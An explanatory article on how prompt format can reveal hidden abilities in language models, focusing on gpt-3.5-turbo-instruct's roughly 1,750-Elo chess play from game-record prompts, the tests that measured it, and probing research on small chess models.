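# Hidden abilities unlocked by prompt format, such as chess play from game-notation prompts

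## What is a prompt format, and how can it hide an ability?

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. The prompt format is how a task is written in that text, including the notation, the layout, the wording, any solved examples, and whether the task appears as one running passage or as messages in a chat. Two prompts can pose the same problem and differ only in format, yet a model may fail with one and do well with the other. The best-known example is chess. In September 2023, users found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at roughly 1,750 to 1,800 on the Elo rating scale when they gave it the bare record of a game to continue, while chat models asked for moves in conversation often replied with illegal ones.

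### From next-token prediction to chat

A language model generates poems and chess moves by the same process. Software called a tokenizer first splits the input text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

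Even the way text is split into tokens can matter. Llama's tokenizer merges the letters "pk", which in one chess notation stand for a pawn beside a king, into a single token. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained language models on written chess positions, and the training did not converge until they made the tokenizer treat each character separately.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To get an answer from it, a user writes the start of a text whose likely continuation contains the answer. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example "The capital of the United States is". A plain question may work less well, because a page that opens with a question sometimes continues with more questions. Further training on instructions and good responses turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model.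 If the training examples are alternating user and assistant messages, the result is a chat model.

A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, explains that software converts the list of messages into one long text, with special markers to show where a message begins or who is speaking. The fixed pattern of markers is called the chat template. Even models built from the same base model can have different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses markers for the start and end of a user's message, while Zephyr-7B uses markers for each speaker's role. According to Hugging Face, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

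The alternative is a completion interface, where the model continues whatever text it receives, with no chat turns around it. Users reached gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct this way, although it was an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. A developer can also write the first few characters of a chat model's reply and let the model continue from there, which Hugging Face recommends for getting answers in a fixed form. A tester who has only a provider's ordinary chat service may have neither option, since the provider's software adds the template before the model processes anything.

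### One position in four formats

Take a game in which both players advance the pawn in front of the king by two squares and White then brings out a knight. It is Black's turn. In Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text record of a chess game, this is:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`

A full PGN file may open with header lines for the event, the players and the result. The moves are in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which gives a letter for the piece (none for a pawn) and the square where it lands, but usually omits the square it came from. "Nf3" means that a knight went to f3, and only someone who has kept track of the pieces can tell that it came from g1. So the model has to reconstruct the board from the moves, in whatever internal form it can, before it can reliably choose a legal reply, let alone a good one. The prompt doesn't have to explain the task, because the next item in the record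 is Black's move, and the model chooses a move by predicting the text.

Chess programs mostly exchange moves in UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`

In this notation, "g1f3" gives the starting and ending squares but doesn't identify the piece as a knight. The board position again has to be worked out by replaying the game.

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) drops the game and describes the position:

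`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The first field lists the board row by row from Black's side, with small letters for Black's pieces, capitals for White's and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, `pppp1ppp` is four pawns, an empty square and three pawns. The next fields give the side to move (`b`) and the remaining castling rights (`KQkq`). The dash after them means that no pawn has just made a double step that the opponent could answer with an en passant capture. (Some software fills in this field after every double step, but the last move here was a knight's, so the field is a dash either way.) The last two fields are the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, but it does have to turn digits into squares, and two pieces on the same column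 can be far apart in the string. A FEN also leaves out the earlier moves, so a model given only a FEN cannot notice that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

In a chat, someone might write "You are playing Black" in the system message, which sets out how the model should act. They might then send a user message with any of the three notations above and a request for one move. The template wraps both messages in its markers and opens the assistant's turn. The chess problem is the same, but the text likely to come next is different. An assistant's reply can begin with a move, a pleasantry or a paragraph about controlling the center, while almost nothing but a move would fit in a game record.

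Junkin and Nathanson point out that a model working from a FEN has to learn one function, from positions to moves, while a model working from a game record must also learn to reconstruct the position from the record. They trained models on each notation to see whether the extra step hurts performance. The model trained on game records chose the top move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, 40% of the time, against over 60% for one trained on FEN strings. However, the FEN model could also attend to its whole input at once, while the other worked strictly from left to right, and each figure comes from a single training run. A Llama model that read FEN strings from left to right reached 58%, which suggests that reading direction was not the main cause of the gap, though Llama had the benefit of earlier training on ordinary text.

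All of this concerns models trained on a notation, which is different from prompting a finished model with it. A general-purpose model's training text may contain far more game records than FEN strings, so the notation that in theory requires the least work from the model may not produce the best play.

### Elo and Stockfish levels

Chess ratings use a scale that Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised for human players. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then for A

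expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a 200-point advantage the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. To rate a language model, testers in effect run the formula backwards. They let it play opponents whose ratings they know and look for the rating that fits the results. A model that takes 76% of the points from a 1,600-rated opponent comes out at about 1,800.

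The 1,800 figure is only as reliable as the 1,600 figure. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human, explain in their FAQ that a rating needs a reference player within a group of opponents, and that ratings from groups with different references can't be compared. Most tests of language models use Stockfish as the opponent, with its strength turned down. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* lists a setting called Skill Level that runs from 0 to 20. Below 20, the program plays weaker moves with a probability that depends on the level. Testers can also request an Elo rating, between 1,320 and 3,190 in version 16.1. Since a July 2019 code change, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, the program has converted the requested rating into a matching Skill Level.

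In Junkin and Nathanson's calibration, Stockfish level 0 corresponds to a rating of 1,320, level 3 to 1,742, level 5 to 2,203 and level 10 to 2,788. They caution that ratings against a weakened Stockfish are not equivalent to human ratings from FIDE, the world chess federation. "Level 5" can also mean different opponents. The chess site Lichess has its own levels from 1 to 8, and a user who looked into the code reported on the Lichess forum that the site combines Stockfish's Skill Level setting with limits on thinking time and search depth.

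Testers also have to decide how to penalize illegal moves. Junkin and Nathanson ended a game as a loss after more than five illegal moves in a row. A stricter rule would lower the rating of any model that occasionally makes an illegal move, even if it played just as well otherwise.

### Ability, measured performance and elicitation

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, write a model's answer as f(x; θ, p), where x is the problem, θ is the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and p is the prompt around the problem. A test score depends on all three. A claim about what the model can do is about θ alone, but anyone testing that claim has to choose some p. Elicitation means looking for the prompt, and more broadly the test conditions, under which the model performs as well as it can. Since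 no one can try every prompt, the best score so far is a lower bound on the model's ability.

Their own experiment shows how much a model's score can depend on p. They took 1,118 chess puzzles from Lichess, used half to search for better prompts and kept the other 559 for the final test. Every model started from the same one-sentence instruction. Six automatic methods then rewrote the instruction, added solved examples or did both, while θ stayed fixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, went from 26.3% of the puzzles to 33.9% under its best method. GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI started at 31.7%, and no method raised its average. The search therefore put Flash Lite ahead of Luna, which had led under the starting prompt.

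Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen task, is different because it changes the model's parameters, θ. Junkin and Nathanson's Llama model found Stockfish's top move in about 0.6% of positions before fine-tuning and about 58% after. Most of that gain is surely new learning, because the model was trained on so many engine-approved moves. But a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so picking one at random would find the top move about 3% of the time. Part of the early failure was therefore probably due to the form of the model's answers rather than its chess ability.

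A higher score under a new format can therefore have several causes, and they support different conclusions.

A new prompt format may call on a skill that the model already had, which is a hidden ability in the strict sense. If testers replace a polite request for a chess move with the bare moves of the same game and the model plays much better, the new prompt has not supplied any chess knowledge that was missing before, so the improvement has to come from the model's parameters.

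A new format may instead make the task easier by supplying help, such as a list of legal moves. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, Black has 29 legal moves, and a model with the list in its prompt can play legally by copying any of them, without understanding the position. A list in SAN can also give away the answer to a mate-in-one puzzle, because SAN adds a plus sign to moves that give check and a hash sign to moves that give checkmate. Lesort and colleagues gave their models the list in UCI notation, which has no such signs. Solved examples also help, as does room for intermediate steps, where the model can write out the board or try several lines before choosing a move. The model does that work itself, but playing with intermediate steps is a different test from choosing a move immediately, and an improvement from the steps does not show that the model had the skill without them.

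The last possibility is that the model gave a good move but the scoring program did not recognize it. Black's most common reply in the position above is "Nc6" in SAN, "b8c6" in UCI notation and "I'd develop the queen's knight" in conversation, and a simple program may accept only one of these. Lesort and colleagues required a move inside JSON, a text format for structured data, and counted any answer that their software could not parse as wrong. Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, a Meta model, had an illegal-move rate of 9% even when the prompt listed the legal moves, and Lesort and colleagues suspect that bad formatting caused some of the illegal answers. Legality is also a poor guide to playing strength. Jev 1.13, another system in their test, picks from the list and so cannot make an illegal move, but it solved 7.3% of the puzzles, compared with 31.9% for Muse Spark.

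Real cases mix these causes. About 78% of the text in Flash Lite's best prompts consisted of examples, and the rest was chess advice. Examples might bring out a skill, teach a pattern or show what an answer should look like. When Lesort and colleagues gave the strongest of these prompts to seven other models, five did worse, which suggests that the prompt didn't simply make the puzzles easier. To separate the causes, a tester can rescore the old answers more leniently and provide the same help in both formats. A gain that remains after both checks is much better evidence that the model already had the skill.

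## How was strong chess found in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and how strong was it?

The idea of using game records to make a language model play chess predates ChatGPT. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) reports that in December 2019 the blog's author asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, could learn chess from a large collection of written games. Branwen passed the idea to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who had a working program within a week. Presser put the result and both players' ratings at the start of every training game. When the program played, he entered high ratings so that the likely continuation would be a strong player's move.

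*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) reports that the program played standard openings well but blundered soon afterwards. Its moves were consistently legal, but Presser and Branwen used a filter for invalid moves, according to *The Chess Transformer* (Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, 2020). Noever et al. trained their own version of GPT-2 on 2.8 million games in PGN. About 10% of its moves were illegal, so they also added a filter for live play.

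All of these people fine-tuned GPT-2 on chess, so the skill was not hidden. For a while, general-purpose models seemed unable to play without such training. Acher found that GPT-3 made many illegal moves, and in the summer of 2023, GPT-4 lost to Chessman Elite, a beginner-level chess computer from the 1990s.

### The "magic prompt"

Some users had noticed by then that how they sent the moves made a large difference. One amateur player posted games against ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, that used a "magic prompt" from an anonymous comment on the forum Hacker News. After the opening instruction, the player sent the entire game record at every turn instead of only the latest move.

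Against the lowest level of Stockfish on Lichess, which the player put at about 850 Elo, ChatGPT gave checkmate on move 22. Against level 2, it was two queens and a rook ahead by move 33, then tried to capture its own queen. Against level 3, it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. The same model did much worse in ordinary conversation, where it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 against the player and by move 14 against Stockfish level 1. The player estimated that ChatGPT with the magic prompt played at about 1,000 Elo overall, with legal play for the first 20 to 30 moves.

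Unlike most later tests, this comparison changed the format and kept the model the same, but it included only four games with the prompt and two without. GPT-4 also depended much less on the prompt, and checkmated the player in 24 moves during an ordinary conversation.

Another user had ChatGPT play 19 games on Chess.com, again sending the full list of moves each time and counting any illegal move as a resignation. It won 11, lost 6 and drew 2 (one of these after the human opponent left), for a rating of 1,402. Chess.com has its own rating system, so this rating isn't directly comparable with the others here, but a model that didn't know how the pieces move would be unlikely to earn it.

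### September 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down some older completion models the following January and recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for several of them. The new model came out on September 18. Just before midnight UTC that day, Slatton (2023) posted that it could play chess at around 1,800 Elo.

Grant Slatton had recently reported failing to get GPT-4 to play chess well. He had hoped to build a bot of about 1,000 Elo and had given the model long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason step by step, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. One reply told him to drop all of that and "stay close to a pure list of moves". So for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct he wrote a prompt that looked like the PGN record of a grandmaster game, a style he credits to a user called zswitten. He entered Stockfish's moves by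 hand, and the model continued the record with its own. It easily beat Stockfish level 4 on Lichess, which he put at 1,700, and lost respectably to level 5, which he put at 2,000. It never attempted an illegal move.

Slatton did not say how many games he played, and his estimate of 1,800 is just a number between the two levels. He had already seen the same number from Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI and had written that "ELO is around 1800". Slatton thought Power was describing GPT-4. Acher later listed Power's remark among the estimates that agreed with his own for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but Power may have been describing a different model.

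Other users soon replicated the result. One beat level 4 with a PGN prompt and published the code. Within hours of Slatton's post, another reported a win against each of the two levels. A third, Joel Eriksson, played the model against Stockfish set to 1,700.

A larger test used a program instead of copying moves by hand, with 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Of about 8,000 moves by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game went to 147 moves. The tester, almost certainly the independent researcher Adam Karvonen, again estimated about 1,800 Elo. *rauno's shortform* credits Karvonen with a set of programs for testing language models at chess, and with finding that GPT-4 lost many of its games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by proposing illegal moves. The 30 games against GPT-4 are therefore better evidence about how reliably each model made legal moves than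 about which chose better moves.

On September 22, Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, described a bot that let anyone on Lichess play the model. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, gave it headers for a game between two world champions:

```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
...
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

The omitted line gives the result as a draw. After every move by the opponent, the program sent the headers and the whole game so far, and read the model's next few characters as its move. Carlini, a casual player, found that the model could beat him. It never produced an invalid move in at least a few thousand. The closest it came was due to a fault in the prompt. An opponent castled on the king's side, which PGN writes as "O-O", and the program sent the record without a space at the end. The model continued with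 "-O", which turned the opponent's move into "O-O-O", castling on the queen's side. Carlini fixed this by adding a space in that one case.

Carlini also tested the model on tactical puzzles, where he expected it to be weak because it does not search ahead. The Lichess puzzle database gives each position as a FEN, but the model played well only when given a full game record. Carlini therefore traced several thousand puzzles back to their original games and gave the model the moves leading up to each puzzle. It passed a puzzle only if it got every move right. He plotted its success rate against puzzle ratings from 400 to 2,400. Its performance on individual puzzles was erratic. In one puzzle rated 2,600, it found a winning queen capture that looks like a blunder because a pawn defends the captured piece, but that pawn can't safely move. In another example, it missed a winning pawn push that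 Carlini called immediately obvious.

Mathieu Acher, who thought too many people were drawing conclusions from a few games with one prompt, ran the most thorough test. He spent $100 on 878 automated games with four OpenAI models, 573 of them with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. He prompted that model with headers for an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves. For most games he set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. The main opponent was Stockfish 16 at several skill levels, which he assumed ranged from 1,300 to 2,000 Elo.

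| Test of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Prompt | Opponent or task | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slatton | PGN, in the style of a grandmaster game | Stockfish on Lichess, levels 4 and 5 | Not stated | Beat level 4, lost to level 5, no illegal moves; about 1,800 Elo |
| Karvonen | Not stated | Stockfish; GPT-4 | 150; 30 | 99.7% of about 8,000 moves legal; about 1,800 Elo |
| Carlini | PGN, Kasparov against Carlsen | Human players on Lichess | A few dozen by Carlini himself | No invalid move in a few thousand |
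| Carlini | PGN of the game behind each puzzle | Lichess puzzles | Several thousand puzzles | Solved one rated 2,600, missed some very easy ones |
| Acher | PGN, invented championship game or altered headers | Stockfish 16 | 439 | 142 points; illegal output in 70 games; about 1,750 Elo |
| Acher | PGN | Program that moves at random | 61 | 44 wins and a draw; illegal output in the other 16 |
| Acher | PGN, starting with 10 random moves | Stockfish 16 | 73 | Illegal move in 2 games; no rating |

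Acher's other three models did far worse. The older text-davinci-003 also continued game records through a completion interface, yet it made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, none of which lasted beyond move 20. A game record alone was therefore not enough to make every completion model play well.

The two chat models needed a different prompt because, when given PGN headers, they tended to answer with explanations or with moves that the program couldn't read. Acher told them in the system message to play as a top grandmaster, then sent each move as a separate message. GPT-4 made an illegal move in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish and had a rating between 1,305 and 1,371. Acher's program helped GPT-4 by completing its pawn promotions, which it did not do for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The chat version of GPT-3.5 made an illegal move in 28 of 30 games. Acher concluded that chat training makes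 a model worse at chess, but the games alone cannot establish the cause, because the chat models also had different prompts and nobody outside OpenAI knew what chess data each model had seen.

### What counts as an illegal move?

Acher found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced an illegal output in 70 of its 439 normal games against Stockfish (16%). Slatton and Carlini reported no illegal moves, but most of the outputs Acher counted were not attempts to move a piece.

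| Output | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0", which records a win for White | 49 |
| "1-", apparently the same text cut short | 4 |
| A pawn promotion without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 |
| The start of a comment, such as "{The" | 5 |
| A move that the rules forbid | 6 |

The model was playing Black in 48 of the 49 games that ended with "1-0", so the output amounted to resigning. Acher analyzed those 48 positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, while 4 were unclear. In the remaining game the model was playing White, so the output amounted to claiming a win.

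The headers may have contributed to this. Both versions that Acher published include the line `[Result "1-0"]`, which means that White wins, and a PGN record normally ends by repeating its result. Writing "1-0" is therefore a natural continuation when the model plays Black and its position looks lost. Acher reports no games with a header that gives the win to Black, so it's unclear how much of the 16% is due to this line.

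Without the 49 games, 21 remain, or about 5% of the total. A simple program could also repair the cut-off results, comments and promotions, which leaves 6 games, or 1.4%. Acher looked at eight truly illegal moves, which seem to be these six and two more from his games with random openings. Three moved a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields the king. Three passed through another piece, one captured one of the model's own pawns, and one went to a square the piece could not reach. Nearly all of GPT-4's 30 failures against Stockfish were illegal moves like these, so the two models differ much more in following the rules than the rates of 16% and 32% suggest.

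The figures also look different when counted by move. The model's games against Stockfish averaged 50 moves and ran up to 174. Acher found that 0.3% of 23,066 moves were illegal, or 0.09% excluding "1-0". Karvonen's figure of 99.7% legal moves is the same rate. Over 180 games, that is about 24 illegal moves, which could affect up to 13% of the games. The two tests therefore agree, and Slatton may have seen no illegal moves because he played only a few games.

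The 16% failure rate is the relevant one for a program that must finish every game unaided, but the 1.4% rate, though still not zero, is a better measure of whether the model had learned the rules.

### From game scores to a rating

In Acher's 439 games, the model scored 142 points, or 32.4%, counting the 70 games interrupted by illegal outputs as losses. Without those games, it scored 38.5%. Acher then estimated its rating with FIDE's method, which adjusts the opponents' average rating up or down according to the score. This gave 1,696 for all games and 1,743 for the completed ones. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 38.5% is about 80 points weaker than the opposition, so the versions of Stockfish must have averaged roughly 1,825.

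The lower figure is fairer because the model was losing most of the interrupted games, and leaving them out removes defeats from its record. The difference is large with Black, at 1,809 for completed games and 1,671 for all games. With White, where the model rarely wrote "1-0", the figures are 1,725 and 1,715.

Temperature made a bigger difference. The rating over all games was 1,742 at temperature 0 and 1,519 at 0.8, where the model more often writes something other than its most likely move. Nearly a quarter of the games used the higher setting, which lowered the overall rating. Acher reasonably took temperature 0 as the fair test of the model and put its rating at 1,750, give or take 50.

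The names in the headers mattered little, although some users believed that the prompt worked because it named Magnus Carlsen. Acher replaced the championship with an ordinary tournament in Rennes between two players with jumbled names, and the model's rating over 99 games was 1,752. The headers still gave these players ratings of 2,737 and 2,612, so the experiment does not show how the model would play if the headers described weak players.

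Acher gives the rating of 1,750 a margin of 50 points, which he chose by judgment rather than calculation. Chance alone would move a rating from 439 games by about 35 points in either direction, if the games are treated as independent. Acher also stresses that the ratings of the model's opponents are uncertain. He took them from estimates for a particular version of Stockfish that someone had posted in a discussion among its developers, and any error in them carries over to the model's rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, similarly offers 1,300 only as a reasonable approximation for Stockfish 16 at level 0.

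The ratings of the Lichess levels are even less certain. The player with the magic prompt put level 3 at about 1,050, while Slatton put level 4 at 1,700 and level 5 at 2,000. A jump of 650 points between neighboring levels, followed by one of 300, is hard to believe, and the player had warned that sources give different ratings for the low levels. Slatton's estimate depends entirely on the two ratings he used, so it adds little to Acher's.

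Acher first placed the model in the top 30% of Lichess players at blitz (fast chess). He changed this to the top 15% after a reader pointed out that Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings. The corrected figure still relies on treating a rating against weakened engines as a FIDE rating, so it is fair to call the model a strong club player but not to rank it more exactly.

### Memorized games and strange positions

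A model can play good openings by repeating game records from its training data, but not whole games, because chess games soon become unique. Karvonen sampled 100 games played by a small model that he trained only on chess records, and by the tenth turn every one differed from all the games in the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but its games against Stockfish lasted about 50 moves, and Carlini's few dozen games included positions that had never appeared online.

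Several people tried to confuse the model. One player in Slatton's thread gave away pieces to create chaos, and the model played legally to the end. Acher tested it against an opponent that moved at random, which produced positions that no sensible game would reach. The model won 44 of the 45 completed games and drew the other by repetition. Another 16 games were interrupted, each by an incomplete promotion or a stray comment. When Acher began games with 10 random moves and then let Stockfish take over, only 2 of 73 contained an illegal move. Similar tests did not support an earlier claim on Twitter that random openings made the model fail, and its author withdrew it.

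The one clear failure was in Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. When a user tried it, the model suggested an illegal move on move 2 from several starting positions. The user did not explain how the prompt conveyed the shuffled order, so the model may not have been given it, or it may have followed patterns learned from normal chess.

These tests mostly measure whether the model's moves are legal. Playing well in a strange position is harder, and there is little evidence on whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can do it. Acher calculated no rating for the games with random openings, because the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage. Results from Karvonen's small model give some reason to doubt that it can. The larger of his two versions won 69.6% of its games against Stockfish level 0 from the normal starting position, but only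 16.7% after 20 random moves. Random moves don't lower every player's win rate. In a match between two weakened versions of Stockfish, the stronger one won 81.2% of the games with or without them.

A human opponent also found the model's play uneven. The player, rated in the 1900s, lost more games than he won against a website that ran the model, and guessed that it played at about 2,000 in fast chess. He then chose an unusual but solid opening, kept the position closed and beat it. He thought it looked no stronger in that game than the chat version of GPT-3.5. One game is weak evidence, but it fits with Carlini's puzzles, where some of the model's answers were brilliant and others hopeless. Carlini also found that the model solved only half as many positions when he replaced the real game with an implausible one that led to the same board. The rating of 1,750 is therefore an average against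 one kind of opponent, mostly from normal openings, and the model's strength in a given position may be well above or below it.

### Repeating the tests

The basic result held up for as long as people could run the model. In 2024 the blogger dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish's lowest setting, and rauno notes that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far ahead of the others. ChessBenchLLM, a public record of chess games by language models, includes games it played on April 22, 2026. In eight of them, it played an opponent that moved at random, and it won six, drew two by repetition and made no illegal moves.

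New tests of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are probably no longer possible. Killed by OpenAI, an independent list of products the company has closed or plans to close, includes it in the final shutdown of the GPT-3.5 models, at almost three years old. Since the model dates from autumn 2023, that puts its shutdown around September 2026. After that date, OpenAI's standard interface no longer accepts requests for the model, and the company never published the parameters needed to run it elsewhere. Acher released his games and code, so others can still recount the illegal moves and recalculate the rating.

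## Why did a game record bring out strong play?

The usual explanation is that the model predicts how a document continues. A record that looks like a game between good players usually continues with a good move, so the model writes one, even though nobody has told it to win. Carlini speculated that because most chess games people post online are high quality, predicting the next word mostly means playing a good move, but he admitted that he had no real idea why the model played so well.

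For a game record to bring out strong play, the model has to infer from it where the pieces are and what sort of players are moving them.

### The prediction account

Let s be the strength of the player whose turn it is. Then

P(move | record) = Σ over player strengths s of P(s | record) · P(move | record, s)

The first factor, P(s | record), is the probability that the player has strength s, given all the text so far, including the headers. The second is the probability that a player of that strength would choose the move in this position. The formula multiplies the two for each strength and adds up the results. This is an ordinary rule of probability, so a perfect predictor's answers would follow it however they were computed.

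Here is an invented example. Suppose there are only two kinds of players. In a certain position, strong players find the best move 60% of the time and weak players 20%. If the record makes it 90% likely that the player is strong, the best move has a probability of

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

If the record makes it only 40% likely, the probability is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

The best move drops from 56% to 36%, even though the model knows exactly as much chess as before.

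One or two mistakes can cause such a drop. The odds that the player is strong have fallen from 9:1 to 2:3, a factor of 13.5. One blunder that weak players make 13.5 times as often as strong players would be enough, as would two independent errors that are each about 3.7 times as common among weak players.

The effect on play also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, the model always plays its most likely move, so it still plays a best move with a probability of 36% unless another move is likelier. Suppose that 60% of weak players and 10% of strong players make the same mistake. When the player is probably strong, the mistake has a probability of 15%, far below that of the best move. When the probability of a strong player falls to 0.4, the mistake's probability rises to 40% and exceeds the best move's 36%. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes plays the mistake even when the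 best move is likelier, which fits the lower rating that *Debunking the Chessboard* reports for temperature 0.8.

A chat about chess resembles documents other than game records, and weak moves may be more common in those documents. But chat training also changes the model itself.

### Joke openings and implausible games

If the model predicts moves instead of trying to win, it should play a terrible move when that move is the likely one. Carlini found such a case in the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move. He kept his usual headers for two highly rated world champions and had White play the opening. The model replied by moving its own king, which is known as the Double Bongcloud and is one of the worst replies available, instead of bringing out its pieces and playing normal chess.

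Carlini guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and that their opponents tend not to be serious either, as in a well-known game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. On a website that ran the model, another player kept moving White's king, from e2 to h3. The model matched each step with its own king, which ended up on h6, and White gave checkmate on move 9.

These games show that s in the formula has to cover more than strength. Two world champions can play a silly game, so the high ratings in the header did not make the silly reply unlikely. The model may also have been recalling the Carlsen–Nakamura game, especially since Carlini's header named Carlsen, but the long king march is harder to explain that way.

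Carlini's other test kept the board position the same but changed the moves that led to it. He used a program called proofgame, which can construct a legal game that ends in a given position, though the games are absurd. In Carlini's example, a player loses the queen to a pawn while working to promote a pawn to a knight, then gives the knight away. When Carlini replaced the real games with games like this, the model solved only about half as many positions. He knew of no other chess program whose play depended in this way on how a position was reached.

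He saw two possible reasons. The absurd moves may have made the record look like a game between weak players, so the model predicted weak replies. Or they may have disrupted the model's internal representation of the board, so that it no longer tracked the pieces correctly.

The kind of failure would help distinguish these two reasons. A model that is predicting weak play should make legal but poor moves, while one that has lost track of the board should make more illegal moves. Carlini counted both as failures and did not report them separately. In the 73 games that Acher started with ten random moves, there were only two illegal moves, so the model could evidently keep track of the pieces after random play. This somewhat favors the first reason, that the model was predicting weak play. However, Carlini's constructed games may have been stranger than Acher's, and a slightly wrong picture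 of the board can also lead to moves that are legal but poor.

Carlini also suggested that the model might adapt to its opponent's skill during a game. In ordinary records, the two players are often of similar strength, so bad moves by one side are evidence that the other is weak too. Acher's games against a program that moved at random are a weak test of this idea, because even a beginner would usually beat such a program. The model won nearly all of the games it completed, in an average of about 14 moves, so if it did adapt, it still played better than its opponent.

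### Inside a small chess model

Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the inside of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but Karvonen could examine two small models he trained himself. The larger has 50 million parameters in 16 layers and the smaller has 25 million in 8. Both learned to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. They were given only the moves, so anything they learned about the board or the players had to come from the moves.

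Karvonen first looked for the board position inside the model. As the model reads a game record, each layer produces 512 numbers, called activations. For every square, he trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies the activations by a table of weights and gives a probability for each of 13 possibilities: an empty square, or one of six kinds of piece in either color. A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, so if it can recover the position from the activations, the model must already have computed it.

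Karvonen tested the probes on 10,000 games that had not been used to train the model or the probes. The best probe for the larger model was right about 99.6% of the squares. A probe for a model with random weights reached 74.7%, probably because so many squares are empty or still hold the piece that started there.

Another probe classified players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the model with random weights. Karvonen had first tried to predict exact ratings, but most of his players were between 1,550 and 1,900, and it's hard to tell a 1,700 player from a 1,900 player by the moves of one game.

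A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also changed the activations and watched what happened to the moves. The method is simple addition:

x′ = x + αp

Here x stands for the activations, p the direction the probe associates with some fact, such as a pawn on c2, and α the size and sign of the change.

To test whether the internal board affects the model's moves, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted it from the activations, leaving the written record unchanged. If the model chooses moves from its internal board, its new moves should be legal on a board without that piece. In 5,000 positions, 92% of the larger model's moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The unedited figure was lower mostly because the model kept moving the piece that was missing from that board. The edit was crude and also blurred the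 positions of other pieces, but the result shows that the internal board affects the moves.

For skill, Karvonen took the average activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players. He then added the difference to the model or subtracted it. The larger model's win rates against Stockfish's lowest level, with draws counted as half a win, were:

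| Start of the game | No change | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row bears on Carlini's puzzle. Random moves cut the model's win rate by about 53 percentage points, and raising the skill estimate restored about half of the loss. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The small model apparently treated the random moves as the work of weak players and continued in the same style, leaving much of its ability unused. The other half of the loss may be due to the model failing to track the board correctly, or the edit to the skill estimate may have been too crude to recover it.

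From the normal starting position, trying to raise the model's skill hardly helped. Karvonen suggests this may be because the players in the training data had an average rating of 1,690, above the model's own level. If so, the model was already playing about as well as it could.

The two estimates also appear at different depths in the larger model, where the board estimate becomes accurate at about layer 12 and the skill estimate is easiest to read in the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the position and a range of possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which move the model outputs. This is close to the formula above, although nobody has traced the computation in detail.

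Karvonen's experiments are the best evidence for the prediction account, but they used tiny models trained only on chess. They show that training on game records can produce this mechanism, and it is reasonable to guess that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had it too. If it did, starting a game with random moves doesn't test for memorization alone, because the moves also change the model's estimate of the players' skill.

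### Do names and ratings in the header matter?

Putting high ratings in the header has almost no measured effect, although the prediction account implies that it should help. Presser had used such a header with GPT-2 for that reason.

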